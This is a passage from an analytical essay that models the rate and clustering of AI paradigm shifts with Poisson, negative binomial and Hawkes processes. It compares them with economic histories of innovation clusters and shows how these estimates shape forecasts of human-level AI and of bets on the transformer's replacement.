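| The Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 4 | 70 | 49% |
| Expert systems, 1980 | 3 | 46 | 54% |
| Statistical learning, 1990 | 2 | 36 | 52% |
| Deep learning, 2012 | 1 | 14 | 66% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 0 | 9 | 53% |

*Calculations from the working list, with one virtual success and without the event that opens the window, except that the 1956 workshop is not a shift.*

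The window from 2012 gives the highest chance in the table, 66%, but is based on very little evidence. Without the virtual success, the chance would be 42%. When uncertainty about the rate is included, the 90% interval runs from 22% to 97%, so a forecaster who holds this estimate should be ready to change it.

Starting the count later is justified when something other than the shifts themselves suggests that the earlier years are no longer relevant. Training computation has grown since 2010, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found faster growth in papers and authors after 2015 across five areas of AI. Both are reasons to start later, but neither is fully independent of the list of shifts, because the success of deep learning probably attracted many of those researchers and much of that computing power. So one shift may help bring about the next, and changing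 which years are counted can't test this.

A forecaster who tries several starting years and keeps the one with the most striking result is cherry-picking, even if they later think of a good reason for that year. They can choose 2012 to argue that AI is about to change, or 1956 to argue that it isn't. The best protection is to state the reason for the starting year before counting the shifts, and then also publish the results for other reasonable years.

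Like the discount factor described earlier, weighting each year by the square root of its research effort avoids a sharp cut-off. Even with effort growing by only 7% a year, this method gives 84%, which is higher than the figure from the 2012 window because the method assumes that the rate will keep rising.

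## Whether shifts come in clusters

The Poisson process also assumes that shifts are independent. That assumption looks doubtful, because deep learning and the transformer came only five years apart and the transformer is a deep network. If shifts come in clusters, four of them provide less evidence about the rate than four independent ones would, and the chance of another depends on how recently the last one came.

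### Three kinds of dependence

One shift can make the next one possible, as deep learning did for the transformer in 2017. After 2012, researchers wrote better software for training deep networks, and many more people learned to use it. The transformer's designers relied on both and took its central component, attention, from earlier deep networks for translation.

Several shifts can also share a cause. AlexNet in 2012 and pre-training on large amounts of text in 2018 both needed cheap computation, which would have made both more likely even if neither had helped the other. A forecaster who believes this would do better to track the price of computation than the date of the last shift.

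A dominant paradigm can also suppress its rivals by attracting most of the money, staff and computers. Neural networks had few supporters in the early 2000s, when other learning methods were in fashion, and today's alternatives to LLMs may be in the same position. This suppression makes shifts more evenly spaced than they would be by chance. *The Poisson distribution* gives family size as an everyday example of such evenness. Family sizes vary less than they would by chance because many couples want exactly two children.

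All three can operate at once. Deep learning drew researchers away from other methods while it helped make the transformer possible. If triggering and suppression roughly cancel, the dates will look random even though the shifts are not independent.

### Measuring clustering

The usual measure of clustering is the variance-to-mean ratio. To calculate it, a forecaster divides the record into equal periods, counts the events in each, and divides the variance of the counts (their average squared distance from the mean) by their mean. A Poisson process gives a ratio of 1 on average. A ratio above 1 is called overdispersion, which Davis and Wu describe as common in count data.

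The working list is too short for this measure. Counting in ten-year periods from 1956 gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 shifts, with a ratio of 0.5. Counting in calendar decades, from the 1960s to the unfinished 2020s, puts deep learning and the transformer in the same decade and gives a ratio of 1.1.

People also tend to see clusters in random data. The mathematician William Feller used the example of flying bombs that hit the south of London in the Second World War. The area was divided into 576 small squares and received 537 hits. A Poisson distribution fits the hits very well, although most people believed they were clustered. Random hits would leave about 227 squares untouched and strike about 138 at least twice, so some squares would seem to have been targeted.

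The same caution applies to the five years between deep learning and the transformer. If four shifts fell at random within 70 years, there would be a 62% chance that at least two came within five years of each other, so one close pair is very weak evidence that shifts cluster. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that one big advance, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, should hardly change anyone's view of how uneven AI progress is, but that two in a row would be stronger evidence. However, he was writing about the size of advances, not their timing.

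### When the rate varies

The negative binomial model allows for overdispersion by letting the rate differ from one period to another. If the rates follow a Gamma distribution, a count with mean m has a variance of m + m²/k, where a larger k means the rates are more alike. Suppose 70-year periods contain four shifts on average, with a variance of 16. Then k is 4/3, and the chance of 70 years with no shift is (1 + m/k)^−k, or 16%. For a Poisson process with the same mean, the chance is 1.8%.

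The Gamma distribution earlier described a forecaster's uncertainty about one fixed rate. More data would reduce that uncertainty. In the negative binomial model, the Gamma distribution describes variation in the rate itself, and that variation remains however long the record grows.

*Negative binomial regression* lists two causes of overdispersion: hidden differences in the rate, and contagion, where one event makes others more likely. Cheap computation would create differences in the rate, while contagion occurred when deep learning helped lead to the transformer. Either cause can produce the same negative binomial distribution of counts, so the counts alone don't show which one is responsible.

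### When one shift triggers another

Seismologists model aftershocks with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Applied to paradigm shifts, it works like this:

1. Some shifts arise on their own, at a constant background rate of μ a year.
2. Each shift then triggers n further shifts on average, after an average delay of τ years. Its effect is strongest at first and fades exponentially.
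3. The rate at any moment is μ plus a contribution from every past shift. A shift that happened a years ago contributes (n/τ) × exp(−a/τ).
4. Triggered shifts can trigger others, so each background shift starts a cluster with an average of 1 + n + n² + … shifts. If n is below 1, this equals 1/(1−n), and the long-run rate is μ/(1−n).

Suppose each shift triggers an average of 0.5 further shifts. Clusters then contain two shifts on average, so the background rate must be half the rate on the working list, or about 0.029 a year. About 61% of clusters have only one shift, and 13% have four or more.

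Because the clusters arrive independently, the variance-to-mean ratio of the number of shifts over a long period is the average squared cluster size divided by the average cluster size. If the number of shifts that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, this ratio is 1/(1−n)². When n is 0.5, the average cluster size is 2 and the average squared size is 8, so the ratio is 4.

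This makes four shifts about as informative as one. In a Poisson process with an expected count of four, the standard deviation is 2, half the mean. Quadrupling the variance raises the standard deviation to 4, equal to the mean, which is the same relative uncertainty as in a Poisson process with an expected count of one. A forecaster can roughly allow for this by treating the record as one shift in 17.5 years instead of four in 70, which leaves the rate unchanged. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 90% interval for the rate then widens from 2.4%–12% a year to 1%–22%.

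The forecast also depends on how long ago the last shift happened. The chance of another shift within ten years is higher soon after one. Long afterwards, only the background rate is left, and the chance is 1 − exp(−0.29), or 25%, instead of 44%.

| Further shifts triggered by each shift (n) | Long-run variance-to-mean ratio | Ten-year chance just after an isolated shift | Ten-year chance in 2026 | Ten-year chance long after the last shift |
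|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 48% | 38% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 51% | 32% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 16 | 55% | 25% | 13% |

*Calculations from the working list, with a long-run rate of 4/70 a year and an average delay of five years.*

The 2026 figures are closer to the last column than to the column for a recent shift, because only about 17% of the transformer's effect remains after nine years. A longer delay would raise these figures. Nobody has measured the delay for AI, and the five years used here is the gap between deep learning and the transformer.

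Suppression changes the forecast in the opposite direction. Suppose no new paradigm can take hold for five years after a shift, and the next one then arrives at random after another 12.5 years on average. The average gap is still 17.5 years, but the long-run variance-to-mean ratio is only about 0.5. The ten-year chance is 33% just after a shift and 55% once the five years are over. In 2026, therefore, a forecaster who believes in triggering should estimate less than 44%, and one who believes in suppression should estimate more.

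### Testing Alexander's list

Alexander's list of landmarks looks much more clustered than the working list. Five of the landmarks came after 1956, and all but the multi-layer perceptron fall in the last 17 years. If the rate were constant, each would have a 17/70, or 24%, chance of falling in that period, and the chance of at least four of the five doing so would be 1.4%.

The 1.4% overstates the evidence for clustering because the 17-year window was chosen to start with deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. Four landmarks between 1960 and 1976 would have looked just as much like a cluster. The chance that some 17-year window contains at least four of five random dates is about 17%, and it is higher if windows of other lengths also count.

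Adding expert systems and statistical learning, which are missing from the list, raises the chance that at least four landmarks would fall in the last 17 years from 1.4% to 6%. If the two smallest recent entries, human feedback and reasoning models, are also removed, only two of the remaining five landmarks fall in that period, and the chance that at least two would do so is 35%.

Even a real concentration of recent shifts would not prove that shifts trigger one another. If the rate has risen by 7% a year along with research effort, the chance of at least four landmarks in the last 17 years is 51%, even if no shift makes another more likely.

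| Model | Fit to the working list | Fit to Alexander's list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | 1 |
| Each shift triggers half a further shift | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| No shift within five years of the last | 3.8 | Impossible |
| Rate rises by 7% a year | 0.4 | 5.6 |

*Calculated likelihood of the dates on each list, compared with their likelihood under a constant rate. The triggering model has the same average rate as the list and a delay of five years.*

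Different models fit the lists best. The suppression model fits the working list well partly because its five-year suppression period matches the shortest gap on the list. If the period were six years, the list would be impossible under the model. A rising rate fits Alexander's list best, but that pattern is partly a result of which landmarks he chose.

One short history is a poor test of clustering because it ends during the recent burst. The rate should fall back in the coming years if the burst is a cluster, but not if the underlying rate is rising. The forecasts for the next ten years are 32% under the triggering model and 97% under a rate that rises with effort, but it could take a decade or more to see which is closer. Longer records are more useful because they contain bursts that have already ended.

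### The case for clusters of innovations

Economists have argued about clusters since 1939, when Joseph Schumpeter put innovation at the centre of a theory of economic booms and depressions. Much of the later debate concerns "basic innovations", which are new enough to create industries. Many writers credit Schumpeter with the idea that these arrive in clusters about 50 years apart, but Silverberg (2003) says in *Long Waves* that Schumpeter never claimed this. Schumpeter expected a radical innovation to attract a swarm of imitators and improvements, which doesn't require unrelated innovations to arrive together.

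In 1975 Gerhard Mensch proposed that innovations cluster because firms have little incentive to try radical ideas while existing technologies are profitable, so they put them off until a depression leaves them no choice. He supported this by showing that innovations were less randomly distributed in time than the inventions behind them. His explanation resembles Alexander's expectation that AI laboratories will turn to new paradigms once scaling stops working.

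Other economists accepted clusters but disagreed about their timing. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) reports that Alfred Kleinknecht supported Mensch. John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete found weaker clustering, mostly at the start of a recovery, and thought that the spread of an innovation mattered more than its introduction. Carlota Perez looked for systems of related technologies, such as the electrical inventions made between the 1870s and 1900. AI's shifts resemble such a system more than a list of unrelated inventions.

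Silverberg finds serious faults in the statistics behind the case for clusters. Mensch relied on a collection of inventions that its compilers never meant to be representative. Kleinknecht and Solomos Solomou, another economist, used tests designed for normally distributed data, although small counts call for a Poisson model. They also compared periods that may have been chosen, in effect, for having many or few innovations, and such periods will differ even in random data.

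### A test on two centuries of innovations

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) set out several precise versions of the clustering hypothesis before testing them. They combined two earlier lists of basic innovations into one series covering 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight innovations a year. They counted each innovation once and used the earlier date when the lists disagreed.

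The series has a strong upward trend, which creates overdispersion even without clustering. De Groot and Franses estimate that the expected number of innovations grew by about 1% a year, which implies a rise from about 0.3 a year at the start to 2.8 at the end, leaving cycles aside. With that trend, annual counts of independent innovations would have a variance-to-mean ratio of about 1.4 over the whole period, so a test that ignored the trend could falsely indicate clustering.

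Silverberg and Verspagen therefore fitted the trend and the clustering together. A negative binomial model with a curved trend fit significantly better than a Poisson model, so some years had more innovations than the trend and chance would explain. However, they found no regular interval between these bursts and no sign that one burst made another more likely. The data supported only the weakest version of the hypothesis, overdispersion. They concluded that claims of innovation clusters driving long economic waves went too far beyond the evidence.

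The lack of a knock-on effect counts against a Hawkes process, because with triggering, busy years would tend to be followed by others. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the series mixes many industries. An advance in chemicals is unlikely to trigger one in transport, whereas AI's shifts come from one field and often build on one another. Experts also selected the innovations, some dates are disputed, and every innovation counts equally, whatever its effect on the economy.

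Silverberg's theoretical model gives some reason to expect more clustering among the largest advances. It treats technology as a space that research gradually opens up, using percolation theory, the mathematics of how connected paths form in a random grid. Innovations cluster in the model even without an economic cycle, and they cluster more when only the more radical ones are counted. This would explain why patents, which mostly cover small improvements, arrive fairly smoothly. If the model applies to AI, paradigm shifts should be more clustered than ordinary advances.

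But progress can be uneven even when the shifts behind it aren't clustered. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert simulated an economy in which innovations arrived at a constant Poisson rate. Output still rose and fell in irregular waves, many lasting 40 to 60 years, because firms took time to invest in each technology. Booms and slumps in AI funding could also result from shifts that arrived independently.

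### Do innovations follow cycles?

De Groot and Franses used the same series and reached a different conclusion. In their Poisson model, the expected number of innovations follows a trend plus cycles. They tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years, one at a time, and combined the five that fitted best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They concluded that all five cycles exist and that innovations cluster where the cycles reinforce one another.

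Two of the five cycles miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. If there were no 34-year cycle, a result at least as strong would appear 34% of the time. For the 13-year cycle, the figure is 11%. The other three meet the threshold, at 0.8% (5 years), 0.5% (24 years) and 0.01% (61 years), but testing 66 lengths makes it more likely that some will fit well by chance. A simple correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.08%, which only the 61-year cycle meets.

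The 61-year cycle also has problems. Only three and a half cycles fit into 213 years. Silverberg and Verspagen found that the trend is curved, and a long cycle added to a simple exponential trend may reflect that curve. A Poisson model also doesn't account for the extra variation between years, which makes any cycle look more certain than it is.

The cycles also don't support Mensch consistently. From 1883 on, innovations peaked around the low points of the economy's long waves, as he would predict. Before 1850, innovations were fewest around those points. De Groot and Franses call this reversal surprising and say the data can't show which pattern will prevail.

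These cycles are of little use for forecasting AI in any case. If the 61-year cycle continued beyond the data, it would peak in about 2002, in the middle of the longest gap between shifts on the working list.

### A century of great discoveries

Another long series, from a different source, covers science as well as technology. It counts the "great" inventions and discoveries in each year from 1860 to 1959. The counts come from the 1975 *World Almanac*, according to R Documentation's *Yearly Numbers of Important Discoveries*. They average 3.1 a year with a variance of 5.1, so the variance is 1.6 times the mean. A Poisson process with a constant rate would produce a ratio that high in fewer than one century in a thousand.

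| Decade | Discoveries | Decade | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860s | 25 | 1910s | 44 |
| 1870s | 26 | 1920s | 36 |
| 1880s | 52 | 1930s | 25 |
| 1890s | 40 | 1940s | 21 |
| 1900s | 29 | 1950s | 12 |

*Totals calculated from the yearly series.*

Most of the extra variation is between decades. The ratio for ten-year totals is 4.6, but it would have stayed near 1.6 if the extra variation were unrelated from one year to the next. When each year is compared only with its own decade's average, the ratio is about 1.2, and it drops to 1.0 without the 1880s, which include 12 discoveries in 1885 alone. Outside that decade, then, the yearly counts look like those from a Poisson process whose rate changed slowly.

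Some of the slow change probably reflects how the almanac was compiled rather than changes in science itself. The fall to 12 discoveries in the 1950s is hard to believe, given how much research had grown. Recognition delay would easily explain it, since the editors were writing in the 1970s and may not yet have known which discoveries of the 1950s would prove great.

### What longer records imply for AI

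A forecaster can't apply the ratios from these series directly to AI, because hidden changes in the rate cause less overdispersion when events are rare. If the rate of great discoveries varied between decades as much as the totals suggest, its standard deviation was about a third of its average. At 31 discoveries a decade, that relative variation produces the ratio of 4.6, but at AI's 0.57 shifts a decade it would produce a ratio of only 1.07. It would lower the ten-year chance of an AI shift by about one percentage point, and nobody could detect it from a list of four shifts.

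Triggering has a much larger effect on rare events. If each shift leads to half a further shift on average, the long-run ratio of variance to mean is 4 whether shifts come every year or every century. It therefore matters most for AI whether its shifts cause one another, and a forecaster can learn little about that from records of unrelated innovations. A better test would check whether major changes of method in several other research fields followed one another sooner than chance would predict.

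Until someone does that test, assuming that each shift triggers half a further shift on average seems too strong for a central forecast. That assumption fits the working list only a quarter as well as a constant rate does, and the innovation series shows no knock-on effects. Assuming no triggering at all is also hard to defend, because the transformer owed so much to deep learning. A reasonable compromise is that each shift triggers a quarter of a further shift on average. This lowers the chance, as of 2026, of a shift within ten years from 44% to 38%. If that decade passes without a shift, the chance for the following decade will be about 35%.

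## What the rate implies for forecasts of human-level AI

A chance of another paradigm shift is not yet a forecast of human-level AI. Getting from one to the other takes further premises, which people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm often leave unstated. Written out, the argument is:

1. Human-level AI needs k more paradigm shifts of at least some stated size.
2. Shifts of that size arrive at a rate that the historical record can estimate.
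3. After the last of them, researchers need d years to get human-level performance out of the new method.
4. The chance of human-level AI within t years is therefore the chance of at least k shifts in the first t − d years.

The last step is arithmetic, so the real disagreements are about the first three.

### Is another shift needed?

LeCun said in the April 2026 lecture described earlier that machines need world models and that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence. Marcus agrees that something is missing. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he put the chance that the field needs a shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%, and the chance that AI will need to manipulate symbols at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%. These estimates predate ChatGPT, but in 2025 Marcus still thought that AGI needed a different approach.

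Marcus had a fairly modest shift in mind. He would count it as a paradigm shift if researchers stopped simply making LLMs larger and used them as one part of a system that also stores and retrieves symbolic statements in a separate memory. Many current products already combine an LLM with search tools, saved notes and ordinary programs. On a generous reading, this shift has begun, and Marcus's premise would then be true without adding much to the wait for human-level AI.

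The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a much larger change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that LLMs will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, whatever further training or tools they get. He thinks LLMs draw nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the edge of existing knowledge but no further. His main evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. This supports the claim that another paradigm is possible, but it doesn't show that LLMs will fall short, which Byrnes says he won't argue for in the post.

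Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a continuous path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many of them would agree, if asked, that important changes of method might come first, but Byrnes complains that they answer every other question about the future as if no such change were coming.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took a middle position in the comments under Byrnes's post. He thinks there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the key paradigm if AGI arrives before 2035. He includes LLMs with further reinforcement learning in that paradigm, and he treats the full automation of AI research as equivalent to AGI. He called the estimate not very well considered, but found it hard to imagine moving above 90% or below 30%.

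The 65% is conditional on AGI arriving before 2035, and it is easy to misread as the overall chance that LLMs are enough. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that LLMs are enough and that AGI needs one more paradigm shift, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2035 in the first case and 30% in the second. If AGI does arrive by then, the probability that LLMs were enough rises from one-half to two-thirds, because an early arrival is evidence that no further shift was needed.

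A better method could also exist without being necessary for AGI. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling students that he bets there is another architecture to find, "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Someone could agree with Altman and still expect transformers to reach human level first.

Another commenter under Byrnes's post proposed a date for testing the premise that a new paradigm is necessary. He argued that growth in computing power must slow around 2030 to 2032, and that easily available training data will be running out. If LLMs haven't automated AI research by then, he would take it as strong evidence for the premise. Until such a date passes, a forecaster has to give weight to both possibilities.

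### How many shifts, and which ones?

A forecaster who thinks a new paradigm is needed must also estimate how many shifts remain. With one virtual success, the chance of exactly one shift in the next t years is (S+1) × t/(T+t) × (T/(T+t))^(S+1). For the working list over ten years, this is 5 × 10/80 × (70/80)^5, or 32%. The chance of no shift is 51%, which leaves 17% for two or more.

| Shifts needed | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Median wait |
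|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 72% | 10 years |
| 2 | 17% | 40% | 25 years |
| 3 | 5% | 19% | 40 years |

*Calculations from the working list, with one virtual success and no time allowed for exploiting the new method.*

Each additional paradigm shift needed adds about 15 years to the median wait. Needing two shifts instead of one lowers the ten-year chance by 32 percentage points, while the choice of prior changed it by only eight.

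Nobody has a good way to count the missing shifts in advance. Marcus says that any one of the obstacles LeCun listed in 2022 might require an innovation radical enough to count as a paradigm shift, and he adds another, building and reasoning about long-term models of a changing world. On that reading, k could easily be three or more. Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet, so a single shift would be enough. Both writers could truthfully say that AGI needs a new paradigm, even though their views lead to very different forecasts.

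Byrnes's single shift would have to be large, however, so the count should include only past shifts of similar size. If the transformer is too small to qualify, three shifts remain on the working list, and the ten-year chance falls from 49% to 41%. A change as large as Byrnes describes may have no precedent in the field. He expects the next paradigm in "probably 5 to 25 years", while stressing that nobody knows. The full working list gives a 49% chance that the next shift falls in that range, with 29% before it and 22% after. The count therefore supports less confidence than Byrnes has that the wait will last at least five years. He bases that confidence on his own view of where researchers are now.

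The next shift also may not be the one that human-level AI requires. The shift to expert systems, for example, contributed little to today's models. Marcus concedes that he could be right that a shift is needed and wrong about what it will be.

The forecast can account for this by giving each shift a chance q of being the required kind. The rate of such shifts is then qλ, and the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − (1+qt/T)^−(S+1). Two of the four entries on the working list, deep learning and the transformer, are also on Alexander's list of the steps that led to LLMs. Setting q to one half on that basis gives a ten-year chance of 29%, while one quarter gives 16%.

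Forecasters who use economic history have the same difficulty. Epoch AI reviewed a model that estimates how often the world economy has moved to a much faster mode of growth, as it did with farming and industry. To get a date for AI from such a model, a forecaster must still judge how likely AI is to cause the next transition. That probability, like q, can't be calculated from the historical rate.

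However, the field keeps what it learned from earlier methods, so even a shift that falls short may make the required one easier to find. The triggering models described earlier would allow for this, but they would need another parameter that nobody has measured.

### From a new method to human-level AI

ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. If the next method also takes five years to reach human level, only a paradigm shift in the first five years of a ten-year forecast would come soon enough. The chance of at least one shift in that period is 29%, compared with 49% over the full ten years.

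Alexander expects a much shorter delay. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that most of those five years were spent scaling up, and that this work is already done. If researchers found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to try it could quickly supply enough computation to train models the size of a human brain. Byrnes makes a similar argument about the five years from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Companies had to build huge data centres and train many specialists during that time, and he thinks the next paradigm will need neither.

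Byrnes goes further than Alexander, since he expects the new method to need very little computation. He guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He thinks it would take zero to two years, and at most about 30 person-years of research, to get from a method that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence. He argues that when a system learns without imitating people, most of the difficult work comes before it can do anything impressive. AlphaZero, which taught itself to play board games, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

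Greenblatt replies that inventors usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He expects a new paradigm to work first on a very large computer cluster, perhaps in combination with LLMs. Somebody would have automated much of AI research on far more hardware more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. He also notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that AlphaZero probably needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to become strongly superhuman as to become skilled.

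Greenblatt's objection counts more against a jump within weeks than against Alexander. Existing data centres would help even on Greenblatt's account, because an early, inefficient version of the method needs the most computation. But extra hardware removes only the part of the delay spent waiting for hardware. Researchers would still have to discover how to train the new models reliably and what data to give them, and neither Alexander nor Byrnes measures how much of the transformer's five years researchers spent on these problems.

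ChatGPT is also a doubtful endpoint for measuring the transformer's delay, because the forecast concerns human-level AI. By Byrnes's standard, the transformer has not led to that after nine years, so the delay is at least that long, and the transformer may never do so.

| Delay after the last shift | One shift needed, 10 years | Two needed, 10 years | One needed, 20 years | Two needed, 20 years |
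|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 17% | 72% | 40% |
| 2 years | 42% | 12% | 68% | 36% |
| 5 years | 29% | 6% | 62% | 29% |
| 9 years | 7% | Under 1% | 52% | 19% |

*Calculated chances of human-level AI from the working list, with one virtual success. They assume that the last shift is the right one and that work on it can start at once.*

The delay has a large effect on a ten-year forecast and a moderate one on a twenty-year forecast. The delay used should match how the forecaster dates the shifts. The working list dates some shifts by first publication and others closer to general adoption, when much of the development is already over. Adding five years to a shift dated by adoption would count some of the delay twice.

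The required method may already exist. The earlier calculation gave a 29% chance that at least one shift has begun since 2020 without being widely recognized. If such a shift provides the required method, part of the delay has already passed. This supports Alexander's remark that laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms, though most such proposals will fail.

Suppose one forecaster accepts Marcus's 90% chance that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, and another accepts Alexander's 60%. Both think that current methods, if they are sufficient, have a 60% chance of getting there within ten years. If current methods fail, both think one more shift followed by five years of work would be enough, which has a 29% chance of happening within the same ten years. The first forecaster's overall chance of human-level AI in that time is 0.9 × 29% + 0.1 × 60%, or 32%, and the second's is 42%.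 Their sharp disagreement about LLMs therefore leads to only a mild disagreement about the date, which is close to what Alexander claims.

If a new paradigm must consist of two shifts, the same calculation gives 11% and 27%. Alexander's argument works well against someone who thinks AI is one transformer-sized idea away from human level, but much less well against someone who thinks several ideas are missing. The length of the AI record gives no reason to prefer either view.

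### Counting insights instead of shifts

The Median Group's 2018 model tries to estimate how much is missing. It assumes that AI advances by accumulating insights, and that human-level AI will arrive once researchers have found all the necessary ones. The calculation has three parts:

1. List the insights found so far and fit a straight line to their number since 1945.
2. Choose a probability distribution for the share of all the necessary insights that this list represents.
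3. For each possible share, extend the line until it reaches the total.

The result depends heavily on the share of insights that researchers have already found. As a simplified illustration, suppose the known insights arrived at a steady rate in the 81 years since 1945. If they make up a share f of the total, the remaining ones will take another 81 × (1−f)/f years at the same rate. That is 9 years if researchers have found 90% of the insights, 81 years if they have found half, and 729 years if they have found a tenth.

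Users of the model can enter their own guess about the share or adopt a Pareto distribution, which gives very large totals a substantial probability. In the simplified case, a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 leads to Gott's formula, which underlies Lindy's Law. The median wait would then equal the length of the record, 81 years. Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts lists the model's median as beyond the year 3000, so the version it reviewed evidently put far more weight on very large totals. That version gives a 4% chance of human-level AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100.

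The forecasts from the working list take k, the number of shifts still needed, as given and estimate how uncertain the arrival times are. The Median Group takes the rate of insights from its straight-line fit and treats only the number of missing insights as uncertain. These insights are also smaller events than paradigm shifts.

The model's better feature is that it treats the total as unknown, since the previous calculations showed how much depends on it. But the share already found is a guess, and the number of discoveries still needed can't be worked out from a record of past ones. The straight line may also be too optimistic if the easy insights came first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. When Epoch AI's staff divided their confidence among five formal models, they gave this one a weight of 3%, compared with 28% for Davidson's framework and 50% for Ajeya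 Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computation that human-level AI would require.

The review also found that models based on historical rates gave later dates than models based on trends in computation. Epoch AI suggested that their long tails most likely correspond to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

### Counting the same shift twice

Many forecasters extrapolate trends in computation or benchmark scores without mentioning paradigm shifts. Those trends already include the effects of past shifts, so a forecaster who adds future shifts separately may count them twice.

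The usual method converts better algorithms into "effective compute", as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes in its survey of earlier forecasts. A new algorithm that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold increase in computation. Cotra's model estimated future algorithmic progress in this way and reached a median date of 2050. The trend she estimated already reflects any paradigm shift that reduced the computation needed to train AI during the years she drew on.

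Suppose efficiency improved a hundredfold in the past decade, tenfold from one paradigm shift and tenfold from many small refinements. Extending the trend gives another hundredfold improvement in the next decade, which already includes the gain from another such shift. A forecaster who then adds a tenfold gain for the next paradigm has in effect assumed two shifts, which inflates the forecast from a hundredfold to a thousandfold.

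A forecast based on the trend alone may be slightly too optimistic, because the past decade happened to contain one shift, while the working list, including its virtual success, gives an average of 0.71 per decade. Small refinements and 0.71 shifts would together produce about a fiftyfold improvement, calculated on a logarithmic scale.

The same mistake can make a forecast too late. Someone might extend a trend to get a date for AGI and then add ten years for a new paradigm they think is necessary. If earlier paradigms helped keep the trend going, the date already includes some allowance for such changes.

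A trend reflects only the paradigm shifts that happened in the period it covers. At the rate estimated from the working list, with its virtual success, a five-year period has about a 71% chance of containing no shift. A trend fitted to a few recent years may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a new paradigm. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, starts too late to include the transformer but covers the arrival of reasoning models. A trend in the efficiency of language models that starts before 2017 would include the transformer, which accounted for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain in their experiments.

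The objection also assumes that a new paradigm does the same things more efficiently. *Moore's Law*, a text from Astral Codex Ten, defends this assumption with the game of Go. With enough computation, a program could play perfectly by searching every possible sequence of moves, so a cleverer program only does more efficiently what was already possible. The text then mocks this argument by imagining a Victorian scientist who forecasts space travel from improvements in ships. He reasons that one could in principle reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, so progress is a matter of making ships more efficient.

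If the missing ability is like spaceflight, no realistic amount of computation under the old method would provide it, and the old trend can't be used to predict when it will arrive. Byrnes holds this view, and considers today's curves of performance against computation irrelevant to the next paradigm because a different learning algorithm would have different curves. Alexander expects a new paradigm to begin wherever LLMs stop working and to continue at the same rate, which would make the trend a good guide even if LLMs fail.

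A forecaster can extend the trend, count the needed paradigm shifts, or average the two estimates with stated weights. It is safest not to add a gain or delay from one method to the result of the other.

### Bets on the transformer's replacement

Some forecasters have made public predictions about the next shift, which avoid the hindsight that affects historical lists. In the best-known example, AI researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. The bet ends in less than three months.

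Prediction sites have given very different odds that transformers will remain state of the art. On Metaculus, where users submit probabilities, will_aldred and elifland asked in May 2024, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. The combined forecast rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025, when 19 people had taken part. *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on Manifold, was at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

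The gap probably comes more from wording than from different views of the technology. On Manifold, one trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines a transformer's attention layers with another kind of layer. The proposition is hard to refute if "Transformer-like" includes hybrids, but if it doesn't, the proposition could fail even though most of the transformer's design survived. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), who survey alternatives to attention that need less computation, ask when and where *pure* attention-based transformers may be surpassed, which would be a smaller change than the end of transformers.

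In November 2025, the historical rate from the working list implied about an 8% chance of a shift before the bet's deadline, while Metaculus forecasters gave the transformer a 2% chance of losing its place. The forecasters were right to go lower, because a method that was still obscure at that point would have needed to win on most benchmarks within fourteen months, and people who follow the field could see whether any rival was close.

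The wager also tests only whether the transformer is replaced, which is narrower than whether the paradigm shifts. Training on human feedback and reasoning models both changed how developers work while leaving the transformer in place. A trader on Manifold cited this when abandoning a bet against transformers, expecting researchers to focus on reinforcement learning and largely stop looking for new architectures. If the trader is right, the next paradigm shift could happen without affecting the wager's result, so a win for the transformer would be weak evidence that shifts have become rarer.

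Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* bears more directly on whether AGI needs a new paradigm. It stood at 44% in February 2026. Its definition of a transformer is broad and includes any model that combines information from different parts of the text mainly through attention, even in simplified forms such as linear attention. The market cancels all bets if there is no AGI by 2049, so the 44% is conditional on AGI arriving by then.

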